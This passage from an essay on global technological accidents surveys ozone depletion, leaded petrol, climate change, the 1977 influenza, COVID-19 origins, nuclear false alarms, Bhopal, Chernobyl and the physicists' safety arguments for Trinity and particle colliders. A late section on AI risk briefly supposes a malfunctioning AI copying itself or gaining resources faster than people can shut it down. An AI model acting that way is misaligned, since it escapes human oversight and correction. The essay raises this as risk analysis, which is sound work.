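The harm would have been much greater without the treaty. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2040, ozone everywhere was as thin as in today's Antarctic hole. The midday summer UV index in mid-latitude cities eventually reached 30, on a scale where 10 counts as extreme.

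In the model, ozone over the tropics also collapses to almost nothing within about six years in the 2050s, which the team had not foreseen. Losing ozone cools the stratosphere, and stronger air circulation cools it further over the tropics. Eventually, clouds form there like those that speed up ozone destruction over Antarctica. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, told NASA Earth Observatory that the quantities might not be absolutely correct but that the basic results were clear.

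The simulation is more useful as a measure of destructive reach than as a forecast, because it assumes that no government reacts to decades of worsening sunburn. But the chemistry could also have been more harmful. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, he argued, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to understand it.

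Recovery is slow because CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years. The 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Even in the best-managed case on record, the harm will have continued for several decades after governments acted.

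### Lead in petrol

Midgley also discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking. Cars then spread lead through the air, soil and dust of every country with traffic. Lead damages children's developing brains and raises adults' blood pressure, which causes heart disease and strokes.

The harm from leaded gasoline was much less of a surprise. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public slowly and without anyone noticing. A federal committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further research, and the industry then paid for much of it. In 1965, forty years after the conference, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued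 that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

The phase-out of leaded petrol began partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers started fitting in the mid-1970s to reduce other pollutants. The new cars therefore needed unleaded fuel. Evidence that lead harmed children added to the pressure to remove it, and other countries followed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

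McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, most of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of about 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol with preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure depends on uncertain assumptions about how strongly lead affects the heart and how much lead came from petrol, but even a quarter of that rate over fifty years would come to 15 million early deaths. Leaded petrol caused no single event that anyone would have called a disaster, but if the estimate is roughly right, it did more harm than any other technology discussed here whose role in causing harm is clear.

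### Greenhouse gases, and harm that people know about

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which slows the escape of heat from the Earth. Its concentration in the air has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) projected in 2014 that climate change would cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. At that rate, deaths would reach ten million after forty years. The projection covers only a few causes of death, so the full toll could be considerably higher.

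The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about it in 1965. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. People have released more than half of all fossil-fuel carbon dioxide since the panel's first report in 1990. Nobody has stopped the process, although cheap solar power and other alternatives have slowed it.

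An accident is better defined as harm that happens before the people in charge have good evidence of it. If they have that evidence and continue, the harm is an externality, which means it falls on people other than those who choose to use the technology. Calling today's global warming an accident therefore seems odd, because people have understood it for decades. Oil companies and drivers don't intend to warm the planet, but if that were enough to make the harm accidental, all pollution would always be accidental, including the exhaust fumes that motorists know about.

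By this standard, ozone depletion was an accident until 1974, and arguably until 1985, since the first warning was a theory that industry scientists could reasonably question. The later damage from CFCs already in the air by then was also accidental. Leaded petrol was an accident for a few years at most, unless the 1925 committee made an honest misjudgement. Climate change began as an accident and has mostly been an externality since about 1990.

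This weakens the historical support for the claim that a new technology could plausibly cause a planetary accident. Lead, the most harmful of these side effects, also had the earliest warning. But knowing about a danger did not reliably end it. Governments acted quickly on CFCs, which few companies made and which soon had substitutes. Agreement on fossil fuels, which still supply most of the world's energy, has been much harder.

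### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in northern China, and by the end of the year it had spread through the Soviet Union and beyond. Most people who fell ill were under about 26. Older people had some immunity because they had caught related viruses before 1957, when H1N1 stopped circulating in humans.

The evidence that people released it is mainly genetic. Influenza viruses mutate quickly as they pass from host to host, so a virus that had spent the previous 25 years in animals or people should have changed a great deal. In 1978 researchers found that the new strain was almost identical to strains from around 1950. The simplest explanation is that it had been frozen since then. Natural ice, such as that in the Arctic, could in principle have preserved it, but laboratories kept samples from that period and had reason to thaw them, because a 1976 outbreak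 of a related swine influenza at an American army base had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines.

Rozo and Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and thought the virus was more likely to have come from a vaccine trial than from a laboratory escape or a biological weapon. If it did come from a trial, the pandemic may have resulted from an attempt to prevent a different one. The American virologist Peter Palese has said that a leading Chinese colleague, Chi-Ming Chu, told him the virus came from trials on several thousand military recruits, but no published record confirms this.

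The outbreak was mild for a pandemic. A commonly repeated estimate is 700,000 deaths worldwide, though the number is uncertain because surveillance was poor. Scientists noticed the strain's strange ancestry within about a year, but by then it was too late to contain the virus. Its descendants circulated every winter until another H1N1 strain displaced them in 2009.

This is the best historical example of a single mistake that reached the whole world. The death toll was low because of the strain and older people's immunity, not because of any safeguard.

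### Where COVID-19 came from

COVID-19 was much deadlier. The WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population. If the virus came from a laboratory, the pandemic was the deadliest accident in the history of technology. The virus may instead have come from animals sold in a market, which would make it a natural pandemic that air travel helped to spread.

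Many of the earliest known patients had links to or lived near the Huanan market in Wuhan, a city in central China. The market sold live wild mammals, and swabs from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, partly because the animals were gone before investigators tested the site.

The argument for a laboratory origin begins with location, because the Wuhan Institute of Virology held one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours a leak, puts most weight on a 2018 research proposal involving scientists at the institute. The plan was to insert a furin cleavage site, which helps a virus enter human cells, into viruses of the same group as SARS and test the results. A year later, the first virus from that group known to have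 such a site appeared in Wuhan. However, the US defence research agency had rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work.

Official bodies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 WHO published the findings of an advisory group of 27 scientists, who concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO's head said that all hypotheses remained on the table. The group's chair said that a laboratory leak "could not be investigated or excluded" because much of the necessary information was missing. TerraDaily reported that one member had resigned that week and three others had asked to have their names removed. In *COVID's origins*, a later article in *Nature*, 23 of the original 27 members again said that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin,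 but they did not claim certainty.

American intelligence agencies, by contrast, have moved towards a laboratory origin. In 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory-related origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a laboratory-related origin, with low confidence. It based this on a new analysis of evidence it already held, and still considered both origins plausible, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as established, which goes well beyond the CIA's assessment. Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reported that the release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, a former US government infectious-disease chief, revived the argument in the summer of 2026.

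The published evidence favours an animal origin for COVID-19, but it would count for more if investigators had seen the laboratory's records. It doesn't settle whether the pandemic was a technological accident. Even if the virus came from nature, a laboratory accident could still cause a pandemic. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England and infected nearby cattle. COVID-19 shows how many people a virus can kill once it spreads, wherever the first infection takes place.

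### A bet on a million casualties

Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, with $400 going to charity.

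Both men set out their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees thought that a growing number of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, that regulation could not stop them all, and that one rare event could wipe out years of gradual gains. Pinker replied that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug.

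Pinker's second point is a good argument against bioterror but a weak one against bioerror, because many more skilled people could make a mistake than would attack on purpose. The 1977 influenza also weakens his first point, because a global release had probably already happened, even if it killed fewer than a million people.

COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties within six months, so the bet depended on where the virus came from. The two men agreed in January 2021 to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 2 per cent chance to a matching question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*. Ridley checked the eleven agencies in December 2024 and found that none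 had endorsed a laboratory origin or seemed about to. The CIA's assessment would not have counted, and it came a month after the deadline.

Pinker won under the agreed rule. In *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), a letter to *The Spectator*, he wrote that his winning "does not resolve the scientific question". He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he thought Rees had probably been right. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. The outcome is evidence of what public health agencies are willing to say, but very weak evidence of how likely biological accidents are.

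### Three nuclear false alarms

A nuclear war that began by mistake would be global and severe. On at least three occasions, warning systems falsely alerted officers to a possible attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing and ended the alert after about six minutes. The Air Force later moved such testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip costing less than a dollar caused more false warnings.

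The 1983 alarm came at a more dangerous time, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Its sensors had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

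On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it flew like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

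Historians and analysts disagree about how close these incidents came to causing a war. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, though popular accounts often say he saved the world. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would have waited for confirmation beyond the satellite data. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called the 1995 incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Sceptics reply that Russia's relations with the West were fairly good, that one rocket was a poor reason to start a war, and that Yeltsin may have played up the episode to look strong during an unpopular war in Chechnya.

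The sceptics are probably right that no launch was minutes away in 1979 or 1995. In each case several people and instruments had to agree before anyone fired, and at least one of them did not. Such checks are less reassuring if they don't fail independently. Suppose a false alarm has to pass three checks, and each lets through one in ten. If the checks are independent, one false alarm in a thousand passes all three. But a crisis can make everyone readier to believe in an attack. If each check then lets through half of the alarms it receives, one in eight passes all three. These numbers are invented, but they show why a false alarm caught in a calm year is weak evidence that the same fault would be caught during a confrontation, and why the 1983 case is the most worrying of the three.

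### Why Bhopal and Chernobyl stayed local

The most famous industrial accidents look very different. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas. Several safety systems were out of service or too small to cope. The official count of immediate deaths is 2,259, and other estimates of the full toll exceed 15,000. More than half a million people were injured. Residents noticed the gas within minutes, but most didn't know what it was or how to protect themselves.

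On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor with a serious design flaw during a safety test. About thirty people died within months. In 2005, a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Estimates that include people exposed to low doses across Europe run into the tens of thousands. The outside world learned of the accident two days after it happened, when instruments at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Crews smothered the fire within about ten days, and the authorities evacuated the surrounding area.

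Both accidents were limited because a tank or a reactor holds a fixed amount of dangerous material, which thins out as it spreads, and a leak in one plant does not cause leaks in others. The accidents that reached the whole world escaped these limits in different ways. CFCs and lead came from hundreds of millions of products at once, and a virus copies itself. A nuclear false alarm could also escape them, because a small error could launch weapons that governments had already built and aimed. How violently a technology fails therefore doesn't determine whether the harm becomes planetary.

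In the table, "severe" means at least ten million deaths, the lower of the thresholds given earlier for a global catastrophe. Leaded petrol and COVID-19 are the only entries that have probably been both global and severe. Neither is clearly an accident, because experts warned about lead from the start and nobody has established where COVID-19 began.

| Case | Global in extent? | Severe? | Both? |
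|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes, though slight in the tropics | No, because governments acted in time | No |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Probably, over several decades | Probably |
| Greenhouse gases | Yes | Not clearly so far, but the toll is growing | Possibly within decades |
| 1977 influenza | Yes | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not a technological accident |
| Nuclear false alarms | No harm followed | No harm followed | No, but a resulting war could have been |
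| Bhopal | No, one city | No, despite thousands of deaths | No |
| Chernobyl | No, mainly Europe | No | No |

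## How well have scientists judged the risk of a planet-wide accident in advance?

Nobody foresaw what CFCs would do to the ozone layer. In a few other cases, physicists have tried to work out beforehand whether an experiment could destroy the world. Each time they concluded that it could not, and nothing so far suggests they were wrong. But if they had been wrong, nobody would have been left to record it, and several of their arguments for safety contained mistakes.

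### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, and if that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might burn through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the work, told his superior and ordered further calculations.

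Hans Bethe, the first to check, recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. He also recalled that, in the same year, the physicists had thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but this later proved very difficult.

The fullest written analysis is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it may not match the earlier calculations exactly. As Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, the three physicists compared how much energy hot air would gain and lose. Fusion heats the atomic nuclei, which pass some of their heat to electrons by colliding with them. The electrons then give off X-rays, which carry the energy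 out of the hot region because air is transparent to them.

The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays remove it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, but fell to about 1.6 at the most extreme ones. Only bombs far larger than any then planned, with volumes of more than 1,000 cubic metres, could heat enough air to such temperatures. According to the report's abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, even those bombs would not start a chain reaction, because X-rays leaving the large mass of heated air would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

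The safety factor was as low as 1.6 partly because the physicists had deliberately exaggerated the danger. For instance, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei reacted almost every time they touched.

They still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

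LA-602 does not estimate the probability of disaster. In a 1959 interview, however, Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. If Compton did say this, he was willing to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, given a world population of about 2.3 billion.

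### The reaction that the Castle Bravo designers left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a new hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

The fuel in the Castle Bravo bomb contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but fast neutrons also break it apart and release tritium, and it ended up supplying more of the energy than lithium-6. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

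The designers' range accounted for uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but not for the possibility that they had left one out. They were experts who understood the underlying physics, and the stakes were high, yet the true yield was almost twice the top of their range.

An error of that size would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair to LA-602, since the bomb's designers wanted the most accurate prediction, while LA-602 aimed for the most pessimistic one. But exaggerating a known reaction protects against an unknown one only if the exaggeration happens to be large enough. Bostrom remarks that people were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

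### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter to *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he brought up another possible disaster, involving strange matter, and called it "not plausible." Johnson (2009) notes in *The Black Hole Case* that, ironically, Wilczek's attempt to calm people seems to have started the controversy.

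Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possibilities:

- **A black hole** might form in a collision and swallow the Earth.
- **Vacuum decay** might begin. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
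- **Strange matter** might convert ordinary matter. It contains "strange" quarks as well as the two types found in ordinary nuclei, and nobody has ever observed it. A small negatively charged lump, or strangelet, would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It could then capture electrons, become negative again and repeat the process until it had consumed the planet.

Jaffe and colleagues thought a strangelet could be dangerous only if four unlikely conditions were all met. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough, be most stable with a negative charge, and be able to form in a collision. Because a collision is extremely hot and a strangelet is cold by comparison, physicists have likened forming one this way to making an ice cube in a furnace.

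### What cosmic rays can rule out

The reviewers relied on observation as well as theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with planets and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, some of the results should be visible.

The argument works best for vacuum decay. About 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth by now, according to a calculation that Piet Hut and Martin Rees first made in 1983. RHIC's planned ten-year run involved 2 × 10^11 collisions. Dividing the second number by the first gives a risk of no more than about 2 in 10^36. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, which weakens the bound for gold collisions to 2 in 10^26.

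Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and it has survived some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, though at lower energies than RHIC's. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the lunar soil at great speed and probably break up, while one made by two beams colliding head-on could be almost at rest.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap. Cosmic rays that collide head-on in space could also produce slow strangelets. New stars would sweep these up as they formed, and a star that turned into strange matter would look somewhat like a supernova. Each galaxy has only a few supernovae per thousand years, and from this they calculated that RHIC had at most a 2 in a billion chance per year of making a dangerous strangelet. They concluded that it was safe to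 run the machine for 500 million years.

That conclusion was wrong even if the calculation was right. At 2 in a billion per year, the expected number of disasters over 500 million years is one. Jaffe and colleagues also mention that the bound could fail if strangelets decayed after a fraction of a second. Those in space would then vanish before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might still have time to do harm.

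### How small is small enough?

Kent thought the physicists had forgotten what was at stake. Dar and colleagues' limit on the risk was 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, that is 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. In the first version of their review, Brookhaven's reviewers had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. He believed the government had approved the experiments partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

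British policy at the time tolerated a yearly risk of about one in a million that a nuclear waste site would kill a handful of people. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with this policy, the yearly risk of killing everyone should be below about 1 in 10^15, even without counting future generations.

As Kent stressed, all of these figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues emphasized that their case against strangelets rested mainly on theory, and Kent accepted that physicists generally found these arguments convincing. But Jaffe and colleagues had suggested in the first version that the cosmic-ray limits alone were reassuring enough, and officials and commentators had told the public the same, so it was fair to ask whether that was true.

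Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a different weakness, that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety because nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. For most scenarios they relied instead on the survival of other planets and very old stars, because people could have lived to notice their destruction. Vacuum decay needed another approach, because the expanding bubble would arrive at the same moment as any sign of it. They reasoned that if vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which implied at most about one natural catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven review had concluded that accelerators were at least a thousand times less likely than nature to trigger one, so Tegmark and Bostrom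 put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion per year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that a planet's formation date is no evidence about disasters that can strike only after it has formed. This objection is weaker against the revised version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay. Vacuum decay would destroy a region of space whether or not planets had formed there yet. Kent's other objection, that the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten on cautious assumptions, is harder to answer.

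| Basis of the limit | Highest possible risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk, among six billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay: past collisions in space | 2 in 10^26 | Far below one |
| Strangelets: the Moon's survival, on favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Strangelets: the Moon's survival, on cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Strangelets: the number of supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
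| All three dangers: the ages of planets and stars | 1 in 100 billion | 0.06 |

### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

By the time CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was finishing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), advances in string theory had weakened Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes in accelerators, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes.

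CERN commissioned a new review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, and 10^31 in the visible universe. They expected any black hole the LHC produced to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation. Because nobody had observed this radiation, they also considered what would happen if the black holes were stable.

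A stable black hole with an electric charge would slow down inside the Earth, so cosmic rays would already have left billions of them there, without visible effect. A neutral one could pass straight through the Earth, but not through a white dwarf, the very dense remnant of a star. Giddings and Mangano (2008) showed in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have consumed white dwarfs even faster, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

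The LHC safety case is better than the one from 1999 because it doesn't depend on any single step. The LHC could make a dangerous black hole only if physicists were wrong about black hole evaporation, electric charge and white dwarfs all at once.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how much anyone should trust a very small number. A safety report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Readers want to know the probability of disaster, full stop. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

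*P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a thousand times one in ten thousand, or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the report's estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Lowering the estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

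Some of the probabilities that physicists have quoted look odd once we allow for a flaw in the safety argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the LHC review, once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. If the chance of a flaw were only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the risk from a flaw would be 1 in 10^18, which is 10^22 times larger than 1 in 10^40.

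Ord and colleagues use retractions as a first measure of how often scientific arguments are seriously flawed. Journals had withdrawn about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large medical database, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Simple slips are more common. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 per cent of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

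This evidence doesn't apply directly to particle physics, because most of the errors in that sample were in rounding or copying, and few papers get as much hostile attention as a report on whether a machine will destroy the Earth. On the other hand, many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. They also point out that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case had overlooked survivor bias. One in a thousand therefore seems a reasonable guess for the chance that a careful argument is flawed, though the true chance may be higher.

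The method's weak point is *P(X|not A)*, the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the example above, changing it from one in ten thousand to one in a billion cuts the second term to one in a trillion, and the original report is then fine. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made the same point about strangelets, noting that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray limits did not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

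For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The risk of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument. That seems too gloomy, because a flaw in one paper would not invalidate the other arguments, and every disaster scenario required several strange things to be true at once. Still, the formula shows that the two sides should be arguing about the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed.

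A second argument makes a risk assessment more reliable if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions, as with the white dwarfs. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to show that there is a danger. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* contains a similar proposal, on the grounds that physicists can normally ignore an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the whole planet is at stake.

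### Bad luck and known risks

Bostrom calls the kind of technology these reviews were looking for a "Type-0 vulnerability". Such a technology carries a hidden risk that, by default, leads to inadvertent civilizational devastation once the technology is discovered. By "inadvertent" he means through bad luck. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been able to coordinate, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. A collider that unexpectedly produced a dangerous strangelet would be a clear example.

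Bostrom contrasts this with a variation on the atomic bomb story. Suppose calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but he would blame a failure of coordination as well as bad luck. Even calculations good enough to reveal a risk can't stop people from accepting it because of a rival.

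### What a safety calculation for AI would need

Nobody has used well-tested laws to calculate a limit on the risk from advanced AI, as the physicists tried to do for their problem. One reason is that the physicists had a definite process to study. Teller asked whether one particular reaction would spread through air, and the answer depended on two rates that they could calculate. The nearest equivalent for AI might compare how fast a malfunctioning system could copy itself or gain resources with how fast people could shut it down. Unlike the rates in Teller's problem, both of these depend on how the system and the people respond to each other.

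LA-602 also relied on a worst case. The physicists did not know how often nitrogen nuclei would react, but they could assume a rate high enough to be on the safe side. No comparable upper limit is known for how capable an AI system could become, or for how many ways it could cause harm.

AI also lacks the kind of natural evidence that cosmic rays provide for the LHC, whose collisions they have repeated an enormous number of times. Nielsen explains why a harmless natural record can mislead even in physics and chemistry. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways molecules can be arranged, while someone who understands them can go straight to the dangerous ones. Developers likewise search deliberately for more capable AI systems, so the fact that none has ever arisen by chance is not evidence about whether they are safe.

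The formula from Ord and colleagues is less useful for advanced AI than it was for colliders, because it matters most when somebody has a good argument that the risk is tiny. If an argument gives a risk of 10 per cent, allowing for a mistake might raise it only to 10.001 per cent. There is no good argument that the risk from advanced AI is tiny, so people have to estimate it directly.

One of their recommendations does apply to AI. They suggest preferring methods that also predict smaller, more common accidents, because people can check those predictions against experience. A theory that correctly predicted how often AI systems cause minor harm would deserve some trust in its predictions of major harm, if both kinds of harm come about in the same way.

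## Have safety and protection kept pace with destructive power?

Safety has often improved faster than destructive power has grown, mostly where accidents are frequent and hurt the people who use the technology. A day of battle killed or wounded a much smaller share of the soldiers present in 1973 than in 1630, although weapons had become far more lethal. Flying is dozens of times safer than it was around 1970. This is the main historical objection to the argument from past technologies. If actual harm can fall while destructive reach grows, greater reach need not lead to larger disasters. The objection is much weaker for very large harms, which have happened too rarely to show whether people are getting better at preventing them.

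### Why soldiers became safer in battle

Trevor Dupuy's lethality index rates weapons against soldiers packed closely together, but real soldiers moved apart. *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) compares the index with the share of an army killed, wounded, captured or missing per day of battle. Around 1630 the winning side lost about 15 per cent a day and the losing side 30 per cent. By 1848 these losses had fallen to 8 and 15 per cent. An American division in combat lost about 13 per cent of its strength a day in the Civil War, 4 per cent in the First World War and 1.2 per cent in the Second.

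Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, found a similar decline across 660 battles. Attackers' average daily losses fell from 18 per cent in the seventeenth century to 1.4 per cent between 1920 and 1973, and defenders' losses fell from 26 to 4.4 per cent. This check is only partly independent, because Dupuy's organisation compiled much of the data.

The decline happened mainly because armies spread out. The table gives Dupuy and colleagues' estimates for an army of 100,000. The last column is the sum of the index scores of all the army's weapons, divided by the area the army occupied.

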